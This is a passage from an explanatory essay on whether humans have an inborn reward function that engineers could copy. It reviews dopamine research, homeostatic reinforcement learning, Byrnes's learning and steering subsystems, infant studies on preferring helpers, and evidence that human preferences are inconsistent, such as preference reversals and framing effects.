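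Two further findings are harder to reconcile with a single reward function, because they suggest that at least some of what the brain learns from dopamine is about what the world is like rather than how good it is. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned about neutral cues unrelated to any reward, and again while they learned about rewards. Dopamine tracked the rats' prediction errors in both cases. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, as when a diner orders apple pie and gets an equally good cherry pie. A single number for how good the pie is would be the same for both.

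Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) manipulated dopamine neurons in mice and changed how forcefully the animals acted, but not what they learned. This result probably does not hold everywhere, because Steinberg's rats learned something with the extra dopamine that they would not have learned without it. If it did, the best-known evidence for a reward signal in the brain would be evidence of a signal for effort instead. Dopamine may well affect both learning and effort. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning*, argue that short bursts of dopamine also drive an animal's responses directly.

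Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic prediction-error finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to either substantially improve the theory around it or abandon that theory. An engineer should be wary of copying the theory as it stands.

### Where the agent ends

In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from the environment, as when a video game awards points for each monster killed. An animal that finds an apple in a forest receives no such signal. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple is only another sensation, and the animal has to work out for itself that the taste is good. Some modellers have called dopamine neurons a "reward retina", as if reward were something in the environment that the brain could sense.

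Butlin reports that Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning with Richard Sutton, concluded from this that the agent in the theory cannot be the whole organism, because the agent receives its reward from outside and an organism produces its own. On Barto's view, the agent is more like a homunculus, a little person inside the head who receives rewards from the rest of the body.

The theorist therefore chooses where the agent ends. If the boundary is the skin, the reward function includes everything that turns tastes and touches into a teaching signal. If the boundary runs around the learning circuits, the stomach, the taste buds and the parts of the brain that register hunger belong to the environment, and reward is a signal that arrives from there. Neither boundary is wrong, but they give an engineer very different things to copy. The narrow one makes the agent simple but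 leaves out the machinery that determines what is rewarding, so a robot with perfect replicas of human dopamine neurons would still need that machinery.

The wide boundary, by contrast, includes too much. Juechems and Summerfield consider a hamburger, which is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one, and less to someone who is nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian. Hunger can easily be treated as one more input, but if moral convictions also affect how rewarding the hamburger is, then the machinery that computes reward contains things that nobody is born with.

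Birdsong shows how elaborate the brain's reward machinery can be. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress corrections to the song. The reward for a note therefore depends on what the bird once heard and who is listening now, not on the sound alone, although the disposition to copy an older bird is presumably innate.

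The choice of boundary also affects what counts as getting a lot of reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways through an electrode, and Schultz and colleagues note that the rats often choose this over food and sex. If the agent is the homunculus, such a rat gets a great deal of reward. Butlin points out that on Barto's view, a person could have a high-reward life through brain stimulation alone, whether or not it would be pleasant. He considers this a reason to be pessimistic about human reward functions as a target for alignment.

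### Reward as the relief of a deficit

One theory does say where reward comes from, at least for bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that a body has to keep its temperature, water, glucose and so on near certain levels, or setpoints. Write hᵢ for the current level of variable i and hᵢ* for its setpoint. The animal's drive is its overall distance from the setpoints,

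D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where H stands for all the levels together, and n and m control how strongly large deviations count. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

With n and m both set to 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food has a drive of √(16 + 9) = 5. A drink that supplies 4 units of water reduces the drive to 3, so its reward is 2. A second drink of the same size leaves the animal 4 units over its setpoint for water, which raises the drive back to 5, so its reward is −2. If the animal had not been hungry, the same first drink would have reduced the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4.

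The theory also explains why an animal that seeks reward stays healthy. If future rewards count in full, the rewards over any period add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

and everything in between cancels out. An animal could come close to dying of thirst on the way and lose nothing by it, as long as it drank at the end. With a discount factor γ below 1, the terms no longer cancel, and over an unlimited future the sum becomes

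D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting deviation, D₀, so it can get more reward only by keeping later deviations small, and doing so early. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the same policy maximises discounted reward and minimises discounted deviation from the setpoints.

It follows that animals should act before a deficit arises, and they do. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance.

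Some behavior is hard to explain as meeting the body's needs. Juechems and Summerfield note that animals keep eating after food has been put directly into their stomachs, and that hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which does not feed them. Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain the saccharin result, because in it the brain estimates from taste how much good a food will do, and saccharin tastes like sugar. Juechems and Summerfield concede that people and animals do some things simply because they like them.

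They nevertheless extend the theory far beyond the body. On their view, people acquire setpoints for money, professional status or moral worth, and try to get closer to them. For example, a student who has decided to become a lawyer studies or turns down a party because doing so brings that goal closer. Some evidence comes from taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when they could easily earn more.

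*A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, by Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, tested whether people balance one goal against another. Volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and the payoff depended on whichever animal was scarcer, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned only 2 units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the supposed sites of the common currency, reflected how far a choice corrected the imbalance, not how many animals the zoo had. But the volunteers were ultimately playing for money, so the experiment could not show what happens when two goals have no exchange rate.

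Juechems and Summerfield use the same formula for reward as Keramati and Gutkin, the distance before an action minus the distance after it. The result is a single number, although they present their theory as an alternative to the usual view that value is a single quantity. The theory does rule out a fixed list of values for things like water and food. The first premise can still hold if the reward function takes the state of the body as an input. A machine with the same function would then also need setpoints and something that runs low. If Juechems and Summerfield are right about lawyers and taxi drivers, the second premise is harder to defend than the first, because people aren't born with goals such as passing the bar exam.

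### Many reward signals

Suppose that the brain produces a separate signal for each kind of good and bad thing: r₁ for food, r₂ for warmth, r₃ for company, and so on. Whether this amounts to one reward function depends on what happens next. The brain might combine the signals into a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

with weights that change as the person gets hungry or lonely. If every learning circuit learns from that sum, there is one reward function, however many ingredients it has. But if one circuit learns from r₁ and another from r₃, and nothing adds them up first, then there are several.

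Fruit flies seem closer to the second arrangement. Marblestone describes about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron in the fly, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Mammals are only distantly related to flies but show some of the same variety. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons with different destinations have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity, and that the classic prediction error is clearest on the path to the nucleus accumbens. Researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre measured dopamine release in two other parts of the striatum while mice learned a task over a long period, and found that it did not match a "total" reward prediction error. Several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons serve several value functions in parallel.

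In Byrnes's model, the older, largely hardwired parts of the brain send out an even wider variety of training signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands. One corresponds to how good or bad a thought is overall, while others teach the brain to predict particular reactions such as crying or goosebumps. A brain like that would have something close to a main reward function, but copying only that function would leave out most of the signals that train the brain.

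Whether the brain adds up its reward signals before learning would matter whenever rewards conflict. For example, a child might get more food by eating alone but miss having company. If the brain adds up the signals first, the child learns whether eating alone is worth it on balance. If it does not, one circuit learns to favour eating alone, another learns to avoid it, and some other mechanism has to choose between them at each meal. An engineer would have to copy that mechanism too, and it is part of the planner rather than any reward function.

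The weaker version of the first premise, that humans have some inborn reward signals, is much better supported. Juechems and Summerfield criticize the standard theory, but even they do not doubt that the brain has dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. Byrnes, however, would copy only some of the social drives. In people, the wish for company competes with hunger, tiredness and fear, and nobody knows what effect it would have in a machine that had none of these.

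## What is inborn in human motivation and what is learned

Newborns like sweet milk without having to learn to, so at least some human rewards seem to be inborn. But people who want to transfer a human reward function to robots are more interested in compassion and fairness, which involve ideas that babies don't have. A child has to learn what a colleague or a just punishment is before it can care about one. The brain forms such ideas over a lifetime and stores them in cells that nobody can predict, so it is hard to see how genes, which are set at conception, could attach rewards to them.

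### Why genes cannot point to an idea

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned this difficulty into an argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with an engineer who wants a machine to value trees. The machine will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the machine believes there are, because nobody knows yet which parts of its network will encode the concept. Turner thinks that genes face the same problem with the human brain. Applied to the fear of death, his argument runs as follows:

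1. A hardwired circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would need a connection to the brain cells that encode the idea.
2. People learn the idea of death. It probably resides in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, whose connections probably start out random.
3. The cells that come to encode it therefore differ from person to person, and genes cannot specify a connection to them in advance.
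4. So genes cannot build such a circuit, and anyone who fears death must have acquired the fear less directly.

The same reasoning rules out inborn circuits that detect whether someone is thinking about family, planning to cheat on a partner or talking to a person of higher status. Inborn circuits that respond to sensory input are still possible. For example, the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain have predictable positions, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

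One objection to the third step is that brains may all develop in much the same way, so the idea of a person always ends up in roughly the same spot. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual spot would fail in them, yet they still care about others. This is a good reply, but sighted people could still have such a circuit while blind people come to care by another route. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4 percent, then 8 percent, then 3 percent.

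In the 1950s, Konrad Lorenz and Daniel Lehrman disagreed about whether a newly hatched chick's pecking is innate. Lorenz, who studied animal instincts, thought it was. Lehrman pointed to research that traced the pecking to movements the chick had made inside the egg, and concluded that calling a behaviour innate doesn't explain how it develops. This matters for copying inborn drives into robots, because a drive that appears in every human may still depend on conditions that all humans share and robots lack, such as development in the womb.

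A commenter on Turner's essay objected that thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old, bodily fear reactions, so learned ideas do reach inborn circuits. Turner asked for evidence that genes had arranged this. Both could be right if the brain learns the connection itself. Turner's argument is strong against direct genetic wiring, but it doesn't rule out indirect routes.

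### What heritability can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks the argument proves too much. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that genes build spines and hearts without scanning the finished organ, and he sees no reason why they couldn't build complex values too. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, answered that they both accept that genes can build complicated things, but are asking how a circuit built by genes can find an idea the brain has learned.

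Miller's other evidence is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

h² = variance due to genes / total variance

If scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to authority have a variance of 100 in some population, and genetic differences account for 50 of it, the heritability is 0.5. Heritability is a poor guide to whether a trait is inborn. The number of legs people have has a heritability near zero even though genes build legs, because almost everyone is born with two and most people who have fewer lost one through injury or illness. A trait can also be heritable and still require learning. Views on tax policy, for example, can be heritable even though no gene contains them.

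Miller also notes that behavioural traits tend to become more heritable between childhood and adulthood, whereas one might expect the opposite if culture took over after birth. Byrnes finds this unsurprising and gives the example of a girl whose inborn reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. If a sheltered childhood keeps her from meeting such ideas, she won't be an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has probably come across them and found them appealing. On this explanation, genes influence values by making some learned ideas more rewarding than others. Byrnes says he does not know what sort of reward function would favour authoritarianism.

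He estimates that describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. These are guesses, but the gap is plausible, since people learn to like most of the things they like.

### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes begins explaining how a small inborn core could connect to learned ideas. He divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience.

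The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, takes up more than 90 percent of the brain. It builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify most of its rules. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to a shortage of food by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. The steering subsystem also sends training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts and people do not, although both have a cortex that learns in a similar way.

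Each subsystem has its own way of processing the senses. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird about to strike, and the mouse runs. The visual cortex might eventually learn to recognise such shapes, but genes don't determine in advance which of its cells will do so. The superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual region in the brainstem, can detect the shape from birth. The drawback is that the steering subsystem has only crude detectors, and none for things like debt, popularity or soy sauce.

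Byrnes bridges the gap with what he calls thought assessors. A thought assessor is a circuit in the learning subsystem that receives input from many cells and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem. The simplest learning rule of this kind would be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
change in wⱼ = η(s − y)xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activity of input cell j, wⱼ is the strength of its connection, y is the prediction, s is the signal that the steering subsystem actually produces, and η (eta) sets the speed of learning.

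The rule adjusts the connections of whichever cells are active when the signal arrives, wherever those cells are. Genes therefore have to specify only the rule, the signal and where the assessor sends its output. The brain identifies the cells for "colleague" or "spider" through experience.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the idea to young children who fear strangers. Suppose that η is 0.5 and that one input cell is active only when the child sees a new neighbour. On the first visit, inborn detectors respond to a nearby adult, which scares the child by default, so s is 1 and the neighbour's connection rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second visit, it rises to 0.75, but the neighbour stays to play and nothing bad happens, so the fear subsides and s drops to 0. The connection then falls to about 0.38, and then to 0.19. On the next visit, the child expects to be comfortable,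 and this expectation keeps the inborn circuit from triggering fear.

Byrnes offers this case as an exercise and does not insist that children's brains work this way. He thinks sympathy and the wish for approval depend on more complicated circuits of the same general kind.

### Laughter as a worked case

Byrnes accepts the old theory that laughter is a play signal, like the bow with which a dog invites another dog to play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and signalling that a fight is only a game makes it less likely to turn into a real one. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he proposes that the hypothalamus or brainstem contains a rule that makes an animal laugh when there is some evidence that the stakes are high and stronger evidence that they are low.

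Being tickled by a friend meets both conditions. A sudden touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck startles the person, and the friend's presence is evidence of safety. The same touch from an attacker leads to screaming because that evidence is missing. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them.

None of this requires much learning, but understanding a joke does. Byrnes analyses one in which a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure he's dead, and the hunter shoots his friend. In a medical emergency the instruction means to check, but on a hunt it means to finish the animal off. Byrnes suggests that the listener's brain switches quickly between the two readings, one alarming and one calming, so that both signals are present in the hypothalamus at once. Everything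 specific to the joke is learned, including the language and what hunters do, but the listener's laughter may be as old as play-fighting.

Rats provide some evidence that play is inborn. They emit ultrasonic chirps when they play or are tickled, and rats whose cortex has been removed still play much as other rats do. So play does not seem to need the part of the brain that learns concepts.

But Byrnes cannot say which cells implement the rule. Destroying one group of cells in the hypothalamus cut rodent laughter more than tenfold, but other experiments suggest that those cells serve defence. He originally included a third condition, evidence that others are present, and dropped it partly because a reader with autism found that it did not match their experience. He also concedes that "high stakes" and "low stakes" are only approximate names for signals he can't specify, and that a critic could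 fairly accuse him of making the theory unfalsifiable.

### Evidence from cells, mice and birds

If genes specify the steering subsystem rule by rule, it should need many specialised cell types, whereas a general-purpose learner could work with many copies of a few types. Recent maps of the whole mouse brain fit this expectation. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews these maps and reports that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons.

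They describe the relationship with a power law,

T = cNᵏ

where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of cell types and c is a constant. The exponent k is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To illustrate with invented exponents, doubling the number of neurons would multiply the number of types by about 1.4 if k were 0.5, and by about 2.8 if k were 1.5.

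The cell counts are good evidence that genes specify the deep regions in much more detail, but weaker evidence about values. Many of the specialised cells may control actions such as swallowing, which Chen and Macosko note requires dozens of muscles to work in a precise sequence, coordinated with breathing. The cell counts are independent support for Byrnes's view, but Chen and Macosko's agreement with him is not, because he inspired their two-part account and helped them with the paper.

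In some reported cases, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair or shame, or act with extreme generosity. Stimulating a deep brain region can evidently cause shame even when nothing shameful has happened. However, these patients had already had a lifetime of social learning, and stimulating cells with an electrode does not show what normally activates them.

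Loneliness is the best example of a social drive with a known circuit. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied mice, which seek company after isolation and interact more than usual when they get it. According to The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus detects isolation and another responds to reunion, much as opposing groups of cells track hunger. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025) reports growing evidence from humans and animals that the brain regulates social contact as a need, like food, water and sleep.

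The drive for company responds to soft touch, which helps Byrnes's argument because genes can wire up a response to touch without any concept of a companion. But wanting company need not involve concern for others.

Some songbirds have dopamine neurons that respond to how well their singing matches an older bird's song, which comes closer to a complete thought assessor. According to Asterisk, Byrnes's theory implies that the bird's brain first learns to judge how close a note is to the remembered song, then uses that judgment as a reward for practice.

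Nobody has yet traced a human social emotion from a learned idea through a thought assessor to an inborn reaction. Marblestone, who finds the theory persuasive, calls it "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would require large-scale brain mapping.

### Values as learned concepts

Even if Byrnes is right about the reward signals, those signals are not themselves values. Sotala defines human values as concepts that people abstract from situations in which they have received rewards. A child might be comforted by a parent, defended by a brother and forgiven by a friend, and form a concept of loyalty that covers all three. According to Sotala, people then value the concept, and the situations that belong to it, for their own sake, so an adult can value loyalty even when it comforts no one.

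Sotala suggests that feelings carry at least part of a concept's value and spread it to other concepts. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then start to feel anxious about occasions when a friend might suggest going there. This resembles how value spreads backwards in temporal-difference learning. Sotala cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games as evidence that reward can shape concepts. In Space Invaders, the program represented situations of similar value in similar ways, even when the screens looked different.

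Sotala's definition explains how people can apply old values to new things. American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks people could accept the change because it took away little of what made land worth owning. A list of inborn rewards could not have settled the question, since ownership of airspace played no part in human evolution. But he admits his focus on feelings is tentative, because people can want things they do not like, as addicts often do.

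Culture may influence human values more than Sotala's definition suggests. Hunger and pain strongly shape what people learn, but they give a well-fed person little guidance on how to vote or what career to choose. In that position, people often act on what they have learned one should do. A child can learn from stories that honesty is good long before being honest brings any reward. On this view, values are mainly ideas that people pick up through language, and inborn drives only loosely tie those ideas to behaviour. That would explain how a book or a religious conversion can change someone's values while their inborn drives stay the same.

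The cultural view is also speculative, and it still depends on something inborn. Praise and blame help turn a story about honesty into a motive, but only in someone who cares what others think. A machine trained on human writing can learn the idea of honesty in much the same way a child does, but it might need the inborn drives to care about honesty.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

Psychologists have looked for signs of inborn morality in infants because they have had the least time to absorb a culture. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known experiment, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a character try and fail to climb a steep hill. A helper bumped the climber up the hill, and a hinderer bumped it down. The infants could then reach for the helper or the hinderer.

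Fourteen of the 16 older infants and all 12 younger ones chose the helper. If they had chosen at random, the probability of a result at least that favourable to the helper would have been about 1 in 480 for the older group and 1 in 4,096 for the younger. Many people concluded that babies have a moral sense before they can talk.

Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, and the infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin replied with new experiments that set bouncing against social cues and found that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

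Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related study in which 75 percent of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box, and found no reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

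The largest test of whether infants prefer helpers to hinderers is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Among those who saw one character help a climber up a hill and another hinder it, 49.34 percent chose the helper. Among those who instead saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

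This is strong evidence against the original effect, at least at the size first reported and with this hill. A preference for helpers could still be weaker than people thought or develop later. Even a clear preference would have been weak evidence for the second premise, because people have been helping a 6-month-old since birth, and an infant might prefer helpers simply because they are useful.

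The null result is consistent with Byrnes's account, which does not require infants to have an inborn concept of a helper. He expects something cruder, and studies of newborns suggest that the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech. Paying attention to faces gives a child the chance to learn about people, but it does not amount to approving of those who help.

### An inborn rule with learned inputs

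Byrnes's account supports only part of the second premise, because it lets experience affect the reward itself. In symbols, the reward would be

r = f(s, b, a)

where s stands for what the inborn senses detect, b for the state of the body, and a for the predictions of the thought assessors. The rule f is largely inborn, but experience determines a. Two people with the same f can hear the same remark about their work and get different rewards from it, because one has learned to admire the speaker and the other has not.

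The rule itself changes over a lifetime. Sexual drives grow stronger at puberty through development rather than learning. Chen and Macosko add that an animal's priorities can shift with its body fat or its dominance over others. Dominance depends partly on what happens to the animal, so experience can change settings even in the inborn part.

Humans could be born with a set of reactions to fairly simple cues, rules for combining them, and a learning system that attaches them to ideas. These may well include the beginnings of compassion, but they do not amount to human values. Geese show how the result of an inborn rule can depend on experience. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can also be a box or a boot. Byrnes explains this with a thought assessor that learns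 what "mother" looks like during those hours and never changes afterwards. An engineer who copied the gosling's inborn rule perfectly would still have to make sure that the right object was nearby during the learning period.

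## Evidence that human preferences are inconsistent

An inborn reward function is hard to observe directly, so many researchers study people's choices instead. If those choices came straight from one fixed set of rewards, rewording a question would not change a person's answer. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that it often does.

Human preferences can be inconsistent in three ways. Noise is random variation in how a person answers the same question from one moment to the next. Context dependence means that something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, shifts a person's answers in a predictable direction. Change over time is a lasting shift, as when someone who loved parties at 20 prefers to stay at home at 40. Averaging many answers largely removes noise but not context dependence, because asking in the same way repeats the same bias.

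### How much inconsistency noise can produce

AI researchers usually model noisy choice with what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, also known as logistic choice. For two options with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

where β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more often the person picks the better option.

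Suppose that A, B and C bring rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that β is 1. The person then picks A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. If someone asks about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in two ways. The person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the exact opposite of all three. The probability of a cycle is

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 + 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88 ≈ 0.064 + 0.064 ≈ 0.13

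About 13 percent of single rounds would therefore make this person look irrational, even though the rewards never changed. In the logistic model, the two cycles are equally likely for any rewards and any β, so if people consistently cycled in the same direction, this kind of noise could not be the reason.

People choose less consistently when options are hard to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a phone plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. It is easy to compare with a plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, which is better for almost anyone. A plan at $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder to judge, because it is better than the first only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month. When Shubatt and Yang repeated choices between payments at different dates, people chose inconsistently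 on about 5 percent of the easiest problems and about four times as often on the hardest.

### Choosing in circles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's preferences repeatedly form cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, and showed the odds as the shaded part of a wheel, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He picked 8 of 18 students after a preliminary session and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the 8 preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but preferred the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 gamble, where the difference in odds was plain.

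Tversky selected his participants, so his result is weak evidence of how common such cycles are. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised the deeper objection that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclical preferences. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order ABC a third of the time, BCA another third, and CAB the rest. Then they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time.

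They proposed a stricter test. Any ranking without a cycle can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a person who switches between such rankings must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Someone who always chose in a circle would score 3. When Regenwetter and his colleagues ran an updated version of Tversky's experiment with 18 people, transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment could account for nearly all of the choices. But the test is lenient. A person who chose in a circle half the time and ranked the options C, B, A the other half would score exactly 2 and pass. The results support the conclusion that stable cycles are rarer than many textbooks suggest, but not that they never happen.

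### Preference reversals between bets

The best-known inconsistency appears when people first choose between two bets and then put a price on each. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with long shots. One safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The matching long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

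In the first experiment, 173 students chose from 12 such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The stakes were imaginary. Some bets appeared in two pairs, so Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the answers for six pairs that had no bets in common (the other six gave nearly the same results):

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
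|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When people contradicted themselves, they nearly always chose the safe bet and then priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose a safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether errors alone could produce the table. They supposed that a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and that everyone makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write a and b for the top row of the table and c and d for the bottom row. The mistakes then drop out of the algebra, leaving

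p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The table gives about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

That argument depends on the assumption that everyone is equally error-prone. Suppose instead that everyone has stable preferences but some people make more mistakes than others. Seven percent prefer the safe bet and never make a mistake. The other 93 percent prefer the long shot, but they choose so carelessly that they pick the safe bet 47 percent of the time. They price the safe bet higher only 5 percent of the time. The four cells of the table would then be about 9, 42, 2 and 47 percent, which is close to what Lichtenstein and Slovic found.

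O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) generalize this objection in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They assume that noise is symmetric, meaning it is as likely to push a person one way as the other. Such noise can make someone who prefers the long shot choose almost at random, but it cannot make that person pick the safe bet more than half the time. Noise therefore fails as an explanation only if the same person usually chooses the safe bet and usually prices the long shot higher.

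O'Donoghue and colleagues tested whether the results of 323 earlier experiments were compatible with stable preferences. In 72 percent of the experiments, people were more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Yet even on the strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20 percent were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. A second set of data, in which the same people both chose and priced, allowed a more powerful test. It rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments. The direction of the difference varied, however. People were more cautious when choosing if they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, but more cautious when pricing if the lottery had three outcomes. The test also assumes that preferences and errors follow a bell curve, which may explain some of the rejections.

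Careless choosing does not explain the original experiment well. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.94, and their ratings were just as high when they later reversed themselves. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* also reports that choices and valuations were each highly regular, which suggests that people do the two tasks differently rather than doing one at random.

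Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A long shot has a big prize, so its price ends up too high. Choosing between bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The size of the possible losses affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the prizes affected only what they offered to pay.

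Researchers have reproduced the reversals many times. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but confirmed it. With real money at stake, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher about 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the stakes were imaginary. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. Kim and Hoffman report in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that people reverse themselves less often if they first watch the lotteries being played, but the asymmetry remains.

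Some people defend their reversals. According to a transcript of his interview with Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student in the third experiment, which used real money, chose the safe bet over the long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his answers. A trader could exploit someone who acted on such answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet, and buying that back for 400. That person would lose 150 points a round without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed themselves. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how such a trade would work, and two refused.

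### Framing

Framing effects are the clearest case of context dependence, because only the words differ. In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one in three chance of saving all 600. The other group was offered the same two programmes, described as letting 400 people die for certain and a one in three chance that nobody would die. As Data Colada notes, 72 percent took the certain option when the programmes were described by lives saved, but only 22 percent when they were described by deaths.

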